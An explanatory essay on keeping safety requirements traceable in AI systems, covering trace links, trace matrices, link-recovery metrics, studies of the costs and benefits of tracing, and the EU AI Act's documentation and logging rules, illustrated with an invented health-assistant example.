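# Keeping safety requirements traceable as AI systems and their documents change

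## What trace links are and what they connect in an AI system

Requirements traceability is the practice, in software and systems engineering, of recording how a project's requirements connect to the other things the project produces. A requirement states what a system must do. Each requirement has a reason behind it, a part of the system that meets it and, ideally, a test that checks that part. A trace link is a recorded connection between two such items, such as a requirement and its test. Safety standards for cars and aircraft require these records, and AI developers now offer them as evidence too. But items can change after someone has linked them. In an AI system, the model, its instructions and the company's policies may all change within a few weeks, and it is then unclear how far the old links can be relied on.

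*An analysis of the requirements traceability problem* (Gotel and Finkelstein, 1994) defines traceability, in a widely used phrase, as "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement", both forwards and backwards. The dividing point is the requirements specification, the document that records a project's requirements. Tracing backwards from it leads to a requirement's origins, such as a customer interview, a law, or an analysis of what could go wrong, while tracing forwards leads to whatever implements and tests the requirement. From studies involving more than 100 practitioners, Gotel and Finkelstein concluded that most of the problems blamed on poor traceability concerned backward tracing. They studied ordinary software in the early 1990s, so the proportion may not be the same for AI.

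*Why and How Your Traceability Should Evolve* (Wohlrab, Pelliccione and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a collision-avoidance system like those the automotive supplier Zenuity worked on. A safety analyst identifies the hazard that a transmission delay could make the car detect an object too late. A colleague writes a safety goal that limits the delay and links the goal to a function interface, which links to the signal for relative velocity. An engineer who wants to change that signal can follow the links back and learn that a collision hazard depends on it. Zenuity used more than 200,000 trace links, and its staff managed most of them by hand.

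### The items in an AI system

An AI system has items that a braking controller lacks, such as prompt templates. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. To work out what happened, investigators need to know which model version, prompt templates and settings were in use at the time, and who had approved them. In many current deployments, according to the paper, that information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

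Eight kinds of item matter most for safety requirements:

- A policy clause is a rule in a law or in the developer's own policies.
- A safety requirement states what the system must or must not do so that a specified harm does not happen.
- Training data shapes the model's behaviour, and it comes in versions like everything else here.
- A model version is one exact release of the model.
- The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a deployer gives a language model before the user's input. Editing it can change the system's behaviour while the model stays the same.
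- An evaluation is a repeatable test of the model's behaviour or abilities.
- A result is what one run of an evaluation produced.
- A release decision is someone's approval to put a version in front of users.

Even items that look informal, especially prompts, need version numbers. *A Conceptual Framework for Requirements Engineering of Pretrained-Model-Enabled Systems* (2025) treats prompts, saved copies of models and training datasets as things to version and trace, so that a team can undo a prompt edit and an auditor can see that someone made it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) observes that changing a threshold can change which model ships even when the training inputs stay the same, so decisions belong in the record too.

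The same paper's standard for traceability in AI requires that, for any item, one can list and verify everything it came from and everything that came from it. Model cards, the summaries that developers publish with their models, do not meet this standard because each describes a single item and omits its connections to other items.

*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which each automated check carries identifiers for the risk it addresses, the treatment for that risk, the objective behind the treatment and the policy behind the objective. Suppose a credit-scoring model has a fairness ratio of 0.65 when the minimum is 0.80. A reader can follow the identifiers from the failed check to the treatment (reweighting the data by group), then to the risk of gender discrimination in credit approval, the objective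 of non-discriminatory decisions, and the policy, which is based on the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines.

### An invented health assistant

The following example is invented. A company runs a health assistant, a chatbot that answers medical questions. The assistant must tell users who describe an emergency to call emergency services. The company keeps a trace chain for this rule, that is, a series of links leading from the policy clause to the evidence that the company meets it. The chain has six items:

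1. Policy clause: the company's products must not delay emergency care.
2. Safety requirement: when a user describes a medical emergency, the assistant tells them to call emergency services.
3. System-prompt instruction: "If the user describes an emergency, tell them to call emergency services at once."
4. Evaluation: 200 written messages describing emergencies, with a rule for grading the replies.
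5. Result: model 3.1, with version 12 of the system prompt, passed on 198 of the 200 messages.
6. Release decision: the safety committee approved model 3.1 for release.

Five links join them, and whoever records a link makes a claim that could turn out false.

| Link | What someone claims by recording it | What would make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Policy clause to requirement | Meeting the requirement satisfies the clause | The clause covers overdoses, but the team wrote the requirement with heart attacks and strokes in mind |
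| Requirement to instruction | The instruction tells the model to do what the requirement demands | An editor softens "call emergency services" to "seek medical advice" |
| Instruction to evaluation | The evaluation tests whether the model follows the instruction | The test runs without the system prompt, or the grading rule accepts "see a doctor soon" |
| Evaluation to result | This score came from this evaluation, on model 3.1 with prompt version 12 | Somebody filed the score of model 3.0 by mistake |
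| Result to release decision | The committee relied on this score, for the version it released | The company ships model 3.2 on the strength of the old approval |

These claims need different checks. Software can test the link from evaluation to result by comparing version numbers, if someone stored them. But a person has to read both the policy clause and the requirement to judge whether the requirement captures what the clause meant, and two competent people might disagree.

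The chain is also simpler than a real one would be. It leaves out training data, but the company may well have trained the model on sample emergency conversations, and the requirement would then need a second branch. The model version has no entry of its own, although the result and the release decision both name it. The result must name it because the result is version-bound evidence, meaning that it belongs to the exact model, prompt and test version that produced it.

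### The trace matrix, and finding links that nobody recorded

A chain follows one requirement. To see all of them at once, engineers draw up a trace matrix, a table of every recorded link between two sets of items. NASA's *SWE-052*, a page of guidance in the agency's software engineering handbook, describes a layout with one row per requirement and a column for each later stage, such as design, code and tests. The team fills in the columns from left to right as the project advances. Reading a row from left to right gives the forward trace, and reading it from right to left gives the backward trace. An empty cell in the test column means no test checks that requirement. An item with no source, such as a piece of design that no requirement calls for, is an "orphan", and the team must decide whether it is needed. A requirement may link to several tests, and several requirements may share a test.

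The usual summary figure for trace links is coverage, the share of items that have the links they should have. If 45 of 50 requirements link to at least one test, coverage is 90%, whether or not the links are correct.

People can add links to a matrix as they work, for example while writing a test. Often nobody does, and the team has to recover the links later by comparing the items, by hand or with software. Existing links also need maintenance. *Natural Language Processing for Requirements Traceability* (Guo, Steghöfer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several repairs that a change can require. If a team splits one requirement into two, a test that checked the original may now belong with the new requirement, so the link has to move. If one requirement used to mention another and now refines it, the link stays but its type changes. If a function moves elsewhere in the system, the old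 link should be removed.

Recovery software proposes candidate links, and a person vets them by accepting or rejecting each one. Researchers score the software mainly on precision, the share of proposed links that are correct, and recall, the share of correct links that the software finds. In an invented example, the health assistant has five safety requirements (R1 to R5) and eight evaluations (E1 to E8), which makes 40 possible pairs, ten of which are true links. A tool proposes 20 candidates and gets eight right. In the matrix below, ● marks a correct candidate, × a wrong one and ○ a true link that the tool missed.

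| | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 | E5 | E6 | E7 | E8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: emergencies | ● | ● | ○ | × | | × | × | |
| R2: safe doses | × | | | ● | ● | | × | × |
| R3: suicide risk | × | ● | ● | | × | ● | | |
| R4: no diagnoses | | | × | × | ● | | ○ | |
| R5: privacy | | | | | | | × | × |

Precision P is 8/20 = 0.40, and recall R is 8/10 = 0.80. To combine them, researchers in this field often use the F2 score, which weights recall more heavily:

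F2 = 5PR / (4P + R) = (5 × 0.40 × 0.80) / (4 × 0.40 + 0.80) = 1.60 / 2.40 = 0.67

A more cautious tool might propose only five links and get four right. Its precision would be 0.80 and its recall 0.40, the reverse of the first tool's figures. The ordinary F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), weights precision and recall equally and gives both tools 0.53, but the cautious tool's F2 score is only 0.44. If C is the number of correct candidates, M the number of missed links and W the number of wrong candidates, then F2 = 5C / (5C + 4M + W), so a missed link counts four times as much as a wrong candidate.

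*Synergistic Enhancement of Requirement-to-Code Traceability* (2025) gives the usual reason for favouring recall, which is that missing a true link is typically worse than proposing a false one. A reviewer can reject a wrong candidate on sight, but would have to search the whole matrix to find a link that the tool never proposed. Berry (2026), in *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Imprecision?*, adds that recall matters much more than precision when true cases are very rare in the input. This reasoning depends on reviewers rejecting the wrong candidates.

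True links are far rarer in practice than in the invented matrix, where they make up a quarter of the pairs. In *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026) report that the share is often 1–5% in existing test sets that pair requirements with code. A well-known NASA dataset that Guo and colleagues describe has 235 high-level requirements, 220 low-level ones and 361 true links, or 0.7% of 51,700 pairs. An F2 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many pairs there were and how many of them were true links. A tool that proposed all 40 pairs in the invented matrix would have an F2 of 0.63, nearly as good as the first tool, but one that proposed every pair in the NASA data would have an F2 of only 0.03.

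The invented matrix also shows how wrong links can inflate coverage. No evaluation tests R5, the privacy requirement. If the matrix held only the ten true links, coverage of the requirements would be 80%, and the team would see the gap as an empty row. If somebody accepts all 20 candidate links without checking them, coverage rises to 100% even though 12 of the links are wrong, and the matrix no longer shows the gap.

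### Four questions about a link

Anyone who relies on a trace link can ask whether it exists, is correct and is current, and whether the evidence it leads to is sufficient. Confirming one of these does little to confirm the others.

It is easiest to check that a link exists, because software can count links. Zenuity ran more than 40 quality checks on its data, and a pie chart showed how many of its customers' requirements were linked to its own functional requirements. Such checks also catch link types that the project's rules do not allow.

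A trace link is correct if the linked versions of the two items really had the claimed relation. If the grading rule in the health assistant's evaluation passes a reply such as "see a doctor soon", the link from instruction to evaluation was wrong from the day somebody recorded it, but it still counts towards coverage. Guo and colleagues describe a score for a whole set of links that combines completeness, conformity to the project's rules and correctness. Software can work out completeness and conformity, but the researchers who devised the score argue that people have to judge correctness.

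A link is current if it holds for the versions in use now. Suppose the company edits the system prompt, replacing version 12 with version 13. Links that were correct for version 12 probably still hold if the edit fixed a typo, but not if it softened the emergency instruction. Some requirements tools flag every link that a change touches. *Developing a Unified Verification and Validation Activity Standard at JPL* (2026) describes a commercial tool used at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, whose "suspect links" feature automatically marks items when related items change. An engineer still has to review the marked items, because a typo fix and a softened instruction trigger the same flag.

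Outdated trace links are especially damaging to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain that established safety engineering maintains a safety case throughout the system's life, from early development to decommissioning. Its evidence must therefore remain valid through every change. Rahimi and Cleland-Huang say in *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) that outdated trace links invalidate a safety case, because the case relies on them for its evidence.

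Even if every link in the health assistant's chain exists, is correct and is current, the evidence may not be sufficient. The 200 test messages may not resemble the emergencies that users describe, so the assistant could still fail people in an emergency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, on cases written by clinicians. In 128 responses to four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection), the tool never recommended care that was less urgent than the case required. But in 33 of 64 responses to severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, it told the user to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the right answer was the emergency department.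 A company that had tested only the textbook cases would have missed these failures and had a perfect result, with sound links back to its policy.

How bad the second figure is depends on the test. The 64 responses come from four case descriptions, each in 16 variants, and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the basic versions of the same four cases through six other models because they had no access to ChatGPT Health. With the original exam-style prompt, which demands a single letter as the answer, 17% of responses were not urgent enough. With patient-style messages, the figure was 50% when the models answered in free text and 21% when they had to answer with a letter. In every free-text failure, the model advised getting care the same day, which the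 graders scored as "within 24 to 48 hours".

The same cases can yield a reassuring or an alarming result, depending partly on what the grader counts as sending someone to emergency care. The scheme by Cilla Ugarte and colleagues includes a field for the reason behind each numerical threshold, so someone at least has to write the reason down. The health assistant's company would have to explain why 198 out of 200 is good enough, and also why a reply that says "get seen today" should pass or fail. In the invented chain, the grading rule determines whether that reply passes, and the person who wrote the rule may never have read the policy clause.

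## The case for requiring traceability in safety assurance

Safety standards require trace links even though safety engineers know the links can be wrong. *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016) starts from the safety case, which has to show that the developers identified every safety risk and exactly how they dealt with each one. With good links, developers can quickly show where each safety requirement came from, which part of the system meets it and which test checks it. Without links, an assessor has to trust the developers or reconstruct the connections. Rempel lists standards that explicitly require traceability, among them DO-178C for aircraft software, ISO 26262 for cars and IEC 61508, a general standard from which several industries derived their own. Organisations struggle to meet this requirement.

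### From a hazard to a tested safeguard

Sahar Kokaly of General Motors describes the ISO 26262 procedure in *Grand Challenges of Traceability*. A team analyses what could go wrong and sets safety goals. It refines each goal into functional safety requirements, then into technical ones that name specific components, and finally into separate requirements for software and hardware. The safety case links every goal to evidence, which may be a test result, an analysis or an expert's opinion. An assessor can therefore start from a hazard, such as a car detecting an object too late, and follow the links down to a test. If the links stop halfway, the safeguard is either untested or missing.

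NASA has a similar rule, which varies by software class. Classes A to C include the software that flies spacecraft, and classes D and F cover less critical work.

| Required link | Classes A–C | Class D | Class F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-level requirement to software requirement | Yes | No | Yes |
| Software requirement to system hazard | Yes | Yes | No |
| Software requirement to design component | Yes | No | No |
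| Design component to code | Yes | No | No |
| Software requirement to verification, such as a test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software requirement to non-conformance, such as a known defect | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Class D projects can skip the links to design and code but not the links to hazards, which NASA added in a later revision of the rule. Teams use the hazard links to identify which components are safety-critical and so need stricter treatment. In one of NASA's examples, a requirement to prevent erroneous commands to a spacecraft's thrusters would link to the control software and to tests that simulate failures. NASA lets each project choose how to record links but promises to check the chosen method "for possibilities of error".

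NASA also cites failed missions as evidence. It blames the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, where one subsystem used metric units and another used imperial units, on inconsistent verification and tracing of requirements. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because linking the units requirement to a test would have helped only if the test compared the units, and a list of failures leaves out missions that succeeded despite poor tracing.

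### Code that nobody asked for

Following the links backwards shows which features no requirement calls for. NASA objects to these "orphans" because they add complexity and create more places for something to go wrong.

In aviation, regulators accept DO-178C as a basis for approving airborne software. It calls for links from system requirements down to source code, and from requirements to tests and their results. For more critical software, developers also measure which code runs during requirements-based tests. If some code never runs, they have to find out why. A test or requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there. Links alone would not settle whether the code belongs, because a programmer can link any code to a vaguely worded requirement.

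### What to retest after a change

If a requirement changes, engineers can follow its links to the design, code and tests that may need to change with it. According to NASA, updates to requirements for the International Space Station often failed to reach every subsystem they affected. Teams underestimated the effects of changes because they did not fully understand how requirements, designs and tests depended on one another. These failures delayed integration and caused extra rework.

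The opposite problem is that a company retests everything, or stops changing the product because approval costs so much. Rempel calls the second outcome the "Big Freeze". Kokaly's group has developed a method that would make changes cheaper. It takes the old safety case, its links to the system, and a description of the change, and marks the parts of the case that the change affects, so the safety engineer can reuse the rest. Links can also include notes on which changes matter, so that renaming a component does not trigger a review.

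Kokaly reports that the method cannot yet handle additions to the system, because it has no way to discover a new element's links to the safety case. Suppose the company behind the invented health assistant lets it read a user's list of medicines. The list might change how the assistant responds to someone who describes an overdose, but no existing link leads from the new feature to the emergency requirement, so a person has to identify the connection before any tool can trace it.

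### An experiment with 71 people

Most research on how traceability helps people maintain software relies on toy examples or demonstrations. *The Impact of Traceability on Software Maintenance and Evolution* (2021) reviewed 63 studies and found that 36 were of this kind, ten were industrial studies, and ten were academic studies such as controlled experiments.

The best evidence for the advocates comes from a controlled experiment by Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed. *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (2015) reports that 71 people repeated real maintenance tasks on two existing software projects, with trace links for half of the tasks and without them for the other half. Antony's *Requirements Traceability When Maintaining Software* gives more detail, but it comes from a company that sells traceability tools. The projects were GanttProject, a scheduling program, and iTrust,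 a web application for medical records. The four GanttProject tasks came from real bug reports, and the four iTrust tasks came from differences between older and newer descriptions of what the software should do. The links appeared in a separate window, and clicking one opened the related file and highlighted the relevant part.

Participants completed 461 tasks in all. Without traceability links, they took an average of 889 seconds per task and got 50% of the tasks right. With links, they took 678 seconds, which is 24% less time, and got 74% right. The "50% more correct solutions" that advocates cite is the approximate relative increase, equivalent to a rise of 24 percentage points.

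An earlier report, *Assessing the effect of requirements traceability for software maintenance* (Mäder and Egyed, 2012), found that 52 participants were 21% faster with traceability links and produced 60% more correct solutions. The two reports seem to describe successive stages of one experiment, so the later one should not count as an independent replication. *Do Software Engineers Benefit from Source Code Navigation with Traceability* (Mäder and Egyed) reports that the links helped people immediately, without training, and that everyone had the same navigation tool for every task. Better software for browsing the code therefore cannot explain the difference, at least among those 52 people.

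Participants sketched their solutions on paper because the researchers wanted to measure problem-solving, not programming skill. The study therefore measured whether people found the right place in the code and a sound idea for changing it. Participants didn't have to get the change working, and the researchers couldn't tell from a sketch whether a fix would break something else.

For safety assurance, the accuracy of the links matters more. The experiment compared having links with having none, and neither Antony's account nor Mäder's own summaries give an accuracy figure for the links that participants used. *ReqToCode* (2026), a proposal for building trace links into program code, treats the result as evidence about well-maintained links and infers that outdated ones are "actively harmful" when they mislead developers. That is plausible, and one participant complained that the links were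 sometimes confusing, but the experiment did not test the effect of outdated links.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing figure. Assume that all the supplied links were correct, so that people solve 74% of tasks with correct links and 50% with none. Let b be the share that they would solve with wrong links, which nobody measured. Links then help on average only if the share of tasks with correct links is above

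(0.50 − b) / (0.74 − b)

If wrong links cut success to 30%, the threshold is about 45%, and if they cut it to 10%, the threshold rises to 62.5%. On these assumptions, even a fairly outdated set of links could help a developer, who opens the linked file and may notice that it is irrelevant to the task. An auditor who only counts links cannot notice this.

### Links and defects in open-source projects

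Rempel and Mäder looked for a similar effect outside the laboratory in *Preventing Defects* (2017). As Mäder summarises it in *Grand Challenges of Traceability*, they studied 24 medium-sized to large open-source projects. They measured how completely the existing links for each component supported a given development activity, compared this with the number of defects in the component, and found a statistically significant relation. *The benefits of traceability during software implementation* (Mäder, 2015) had already combined the experiment with a similar study of defects and concluded that traceability "significantly improves" the speed and quality of development.

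Neither summary gives the size of the effect on defects, which anyone deciding whether traceability links are worth maintaining needs to know. "Significant" means only that chance is an unlikely explanation. With enough data, a 5% difference could be significant, and so could a 50% one.

The correlation also cannot show that links prevented the defects. An experienced maintainer of a payment component might link every change to a requirement and also test every change, while volunteers hurrying to write the export component do neither. The payment component would have more complete links and fewer defects, but deleting its links would not create any bugs. A difficult component might also get rushed fixes that are both badly recorded and badly made. Researchers can adjust for differences they measure, such as component size, but they can rarely measure how careful developers are. A stronger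 test would randomly assign similar components to full tracing or none, then count the defects.

The experiment partly fills this gap because the researchers chose which tasks came with links. It supports the claim that links help people change unfamiliar code. The further claim that a product with complete links is safer rests on the correlation and the reasoning in the standards.

### What the EU AI Act requires

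In an ordinary program, a trace link can lead from a requirement to code that an engineer can read. In *Grand Challenges of Traceability*, Borg, Englund and Durán ask what the link should lead to when a neural network has to make a car stop for pedestrians. They suggest three possible endpoints: a "safety cage" around the network, a version of the network that people can interpret, or the examples used to train and test it. They remain confident that traceability will be the foundation of the safety case. Neural networks most hinder the search for orphans, which are behaviors that no requirement calls for, because nobody can list everything a network might do and trace each behavior to a requirement.

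The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems partly by how much harm they could do, and it sets the heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Article 11, as amended in July 2026 by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires technical documentation for these systems to "demonstrate that the high-risk AI system complies with the requirements" and to give authorities the information they need to assess compliance. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. A company could use a trace matrix to connect the Act's requirements to its tests, but the article does not require this or any other method.

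The European Commission's *Article 12* uses "traceability" to mean recording how a system operates, rather than tracing its safety requirements. High-risk systems must automatically log events to provide "a level of traceability of the functioning" of the system. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, they must at least record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result.

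The health assistant's log might record that on 4 May model 3.1, running with version 13 of the system prompt, told a user with chest pain to "seek medical advice". An investigator could use the log to reconstruct what happened, but it would not show that the reply broke the emergency requirement, which policy clause the requirement came from, or whether any evaluation had covered such a message. Even a perfect trace matrix would not record the exchange with that user.

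The usual logs may not record enough even for investigating incidents. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* says they typically hold inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. It argues that this is not enough for work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or from people not exercising their assigned oversight.

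The Act's rule on changes offers a better argument for requirement links than Article 12 does. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page reproduces the definition of a "substantial modification". It is a change made after release that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change calls for a new assessment. A company has to know which requirements depend on the system prompt to decide whether an edit to it qualifies, and engineers use links to answer this kind of question.

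No company has yet had to meet these duties. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products. The amending regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that following those standards will create a presumption that a provider complies with the corresponding duties. If the standards require requirement links, those links will have legal weight that the Act itself does not give them.

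The postponement does not cover general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that their developers' existing duties continue. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the EU's voluntary code of practice of July 2025. Under the code, developers of the models with the most serious potential risks are expected to explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider the risks acceptable, and to update the explanation if something undermines it. The code does not require a trace matrix either.

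### What current traceability claims promise

Claims about traceability in AI often concern where a model came from. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, connects Article 12 to existing tools. Engineers can use logs to find which inputs caused unwanted behaviour, dataset identifiers to find what data the developers used, and a unique run number to reconstruct "a complete model generation process". An engineer with all of this can find out how a company produced model 3.1, but the guide does not say that these records link the model to the safety requirements it should meet.

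Under the broader standard in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, an auditor could also establish that a particular evaluation produced the score behind a release. That would not show whether the evaluation was the right one for the policy clause. The scheme by Cilla Ugarte and colleagues comes closer to showing this, because it at least records why someone thought each check was relevant.

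*ReqToCode* argues that links go out of date because teams store them separately from the code. It promises to prevent this from happening unnoticed by putting each requirement's identity into the code's type system, the programming language's rules for how parts of a program fit together. This could keep a requirement's identity attached to a function through later edits, but a programmer could still change the function so that it no longer does what the requirement says. The type system also does not check the model or the paragraph of English in the system prompt, which together produce much of the health assistant's emergency behaviour.

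Even people who sell traceability tools see a risk in claims that documentation is complete. On the itemis website, Antony notes that AI can now produce trace matrices and safety cases with complete structures and correct terminology, and asks what people are verifying when they check such documents.

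## The case that trace links cost more than they return

Developers often create trace links that only other people use. *Collaborative traceability management* (Wohlrab, Knauss and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with 24 people from 15 industrial projects in Sweden and Germany. Many described this division between creators and users, including a change leader at a telecommunications company, who said that developers complain a lot about having to think of traceability, while the people who really use the links are project managers and support staff.

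Sceptics argue that a developer who gains nothing from a link has little reason to record it early, check it carefully or correct it later, so the company pays for links that nobody should trust. The chief technical officer of a software company told the interviewers that the problem reinforces itself, because people don't use links they don't trust and nobody improves links that go unused. A team leader elsewhere preferred a missing link to a wrong one, because people who find no link will at least look somewhere else.

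### Links made for the certifier

*Factors Influencing Requirements Traceability Practice* (Ramesh, 1998) reports on focus groups in 26 organisations that built large systems, and sorts the organisations into "low-end" and "high-end" users of traceability.

| | Low-end users | High-end users |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations (participants) | 9 (54) | 17 (84) |
| Typical system | About 1,000 requirements | About 10,000 requirements |
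| Experience with traceability | 0–2 years | 5–10 years |
| Why they trace | A sponsor or a standard demands it | They expect a better system that is easier to maintain |
| Who records the links | Often outside contractors | The development staff |
| What they trace | Every requirement in the same detail | Often only critical requirements in detail |

Managers in the low-end group saw tracing as a necessary evil and attempted it only when the documents were due. Most of their trace matrices were obsolete by the time the customer received them. One participant said that if nobody pays you to trace, you don't do it. An auditor can conclude from such a matrix only that somebody filled it in before the deadline, and can't tell whether the team used it to build a safe system.

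The high-end group is a problem for the sceptics, since it was nearly twice as large as the low-end group and its managers believed that tracing was worthwhile. But its systems were also about ten times bigger, so these organisations may have gained more from the same practice. An engineer can perhaps keep 1,000 requirements roughly in mind, but nobody can do that with 10,000. Ramesh also did not choose the organisations at random, so the 17 to 9 split is weak evidence about industry as a whole.

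### The traceability benefit problem

Arkley and Riddle (2005), in *Overcoming the Traceability Benefit Problem*, argue that engineers record links badly because they see no direct benefit to their own work. In *Benefits of Traceability in Software Development*, Arkley (2007) explains why delegating the job fails too. Arkley interviewed 19 engineers on nine aerospace projects at BAE Systems, a British defence company. All disliked their traceability tools, and data entry was the most common complaint. Several projects had therefore handed data entry to a separate quality team. This left the developers with less to do, but wrong links increased and the records still lagged behind the product. One engineer called the result a "quality, rubber stamping process".

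Arkley's explanation is that some design decisions are never written down. Engineers settle an ambiguous requirement in conversation, or reuse a design that worked last time. In the invented health assistant, the developer who wrote the emergency instruction may remember that the team agreed to count overdoses as emergencies. A colleague from the quality department couldn't learn this by comparing the requirement with the instruction. So the people who get nothing from recording the links are the ones who can record them accurately.

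The survey probably overstates the problem across the industry, because BAE Systems managers asked for it after struggling to get engineers to record links. Arkley also suspects that some complaints about tools were excuses, and that engineers who wanted the links would have fixed the tools. Small teams working in one place had no formal tracing and relied on talking to each other, while every multinational project had a formal process with tools.

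Some engineers also have reason to resist tracing, because it could hurt their careers. Blaauboer, Sikkel and Aydin call it "an expensive and politically sensitive endeavor". Participants in all but two of Ramesh's focus groups considered it a very important issue that people may fear for their jobs if tracing makes them write down what only they know. A record of who made each decision can also be used in a performance review. One high-end organisation responded by making a whole group accountable for each critical decision.

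### A team that used its own links

The benefit problem should disappear when the same people create and use the links, as they did in one of the surveyed teams. *Tailoring Traceability Information to Business Needs* (Arkley, Riddle and Brookes, 2006) describes four or five BAE Systems engineers in Plymouth who produced variants of a motion sensor for stability control in cars. They entered their links by hand. When a customer ordered a new variant, they compared its specification with earlier ones and followed the links to see which tests they could reuse. About 65% of the high-level tests and 54% of the more detailed test cases needed minor changes at most.

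The links also helped the engineers in arguments with the customer. If the customer changed the specification halfway through, the engineers could show what the change would affect and negotiate over it. They considered the traceability system central to their development process and thought it was worth the typing.

The paper credits the system with an increase in profitability, but it reports neither the hours the team spent on links nor the money it saved, and one of its authors worked for the company. Still, it shows that engineers don't object to links as such. An AI developer that releases a new model version every few weeks must similarly decide each time which evaluations to repeat or rewrite. If the people who maintain the links also have to make that decision, they have a reason to keep the links accurate.

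### Costly, but worth it?

The best recent survey of opinion supports half of the sceptics' case, that tracing is costly. In *Why don't we trace?*, Ruiz, Hu and Dalpiaz (2023) surveyed 55 practitioners and interviewed 14, eight of whom had also taken the survey. Four in five respondents agreed that cost, in money, time and effort, was the main obstacle to adopting traceability or making it more mature. Most of the work was manual. One interviewee described linking tasks in Trello, a planning tool, by copying the web address of one card into another.

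Yet only 37% of the practitioners agreed that the costs outweigh the expected benefits, and 86% said that traceability was highly important for software development. Their answers are evidence against the claim that tracing is plainly a waste of money, because they see the work up close.

Two explanations could reconcile these answers. One is the benefit problem again. A product owner said that the people who benefit are mostly not the ones who bear the costs, so a link can be good value for the company and a nuisance to the developer who makes it. The other is the survey's wording. The statement about obstacles concerned adopting or extending traceability, while the statement about value concerned traceability in general, so a company's existing links could be worth their cost even if additional ones would not be. On either explanation, the claim that links cost more than they return is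 too broad. Sceptics could more easily defend the claim that links cost more than they return to the people who make them, or that companies trace too many things.

I would not lean hard on the 37%, though.

Of the 55 respondents, 47 already used traceability at least sometimes, and people who had given up on it were less likely to answer a survey about it. Even a random sample of 53 answers to that question would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The respondents were also guessing to some extent, since 68% said they should or must have a clearer overview of the costs and benefits. One interviewee said the benefits are "minimal, or unknown right now" and the costs are much more apparent.

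The answers from people who work on safety-critical systems are less encouraging for advocates of tracing. Among those who traced, 65% gave a mandate as a reason and 47% gave expected benefits, compared with 40% and 66% among the other respondents who traced. The groups are small enough that these differences could be chance, but they fit Ramesh's low-end pattern. They also matter because auditors most need the links to be more than a formality in safety-critical work.

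### What anyone has measured

None of these studies timed people at work. The closest estimate of the labour involved comes from the telecommunications project whose developers complained. The project had six to eight members and kept its links in a spreadsheet, which one person worked full time to keep up to date. If that person was one of the six to eight, upkeep took 13–17% of the project's labour. This figure comes from a single project and can't be applied to another without knowing how many links there were and how often the linked items changed.

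In *Effort and Quality of Recovering Requirements-to-Code Traces*, Egyed, Graf and Grünbacher (2010) studied how people recover trace links, because they thought surprisingly little was known about it. They had 100 people, half with industrial experience, recover links for two open-source systems. In one experiment the participants linked requirements to classes, which are fairly large units of code, and in the other to methods, the smaller units inside a class. They cast more than 125,000 votes, about 1,250 each.

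The published summary gives the number of votes but not the time per link. Still, the number alone shows why recovering links takes so much work. Assuming ten seconds to a minute per vote, 1,250 votes would take between three and a half and almost 21 hours. That covers only finding the links once, in software that doesn't change in the meantime, and maintaining them takes further work.

The most useful source on upkeep in safety work is *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016). It collected 97 valid responses from 28 countries about how people work out what a change does to the safety evidence. For changes to requirements, 40% of respondents said they did this entirely by hand. The share was 56% for changes to safety cases and 68% for changes to assumptions about how and where people will operate the system. One respondent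 added that even with tools, a person always assesses the impact. The survey is ten years old, and the tools have probably improved since.

Of the respondents, 47% said that in most or all projects they had trouble estimating the effort needed to manage a change. Many of these companies would therefore have struggled to supply good cost data even if asked. But 37% said that in most or all projects they had too few links to know accurately what a change would affect. Poor tracing takes time too, so a sceptic who adds up the hours spent on links should subtract the hours people would otherwise spend searching.

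A good study of whether trace links are worth the effort would follow one project for months and record how many links it had, how many each change affected, how long each check took and how many errors the checks caught. None of the studies above reports all four.

### A rough upkeep budget

Without such data, the best anyone can do is to make the assumptions explicit:

hours per period = links × share touched per period × minutes per check / 60

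A link is "touched" when an item at either end changes. Suppose the health assistant has 2,000 links. All the inputs in this table are assumed, and the results are in hours of work per fortnight.

| Minutes per check | 5% of links touched | 30% of links touched |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 20 |
| 10 | 17 | 100 |
| 30 | 50 | 300 |

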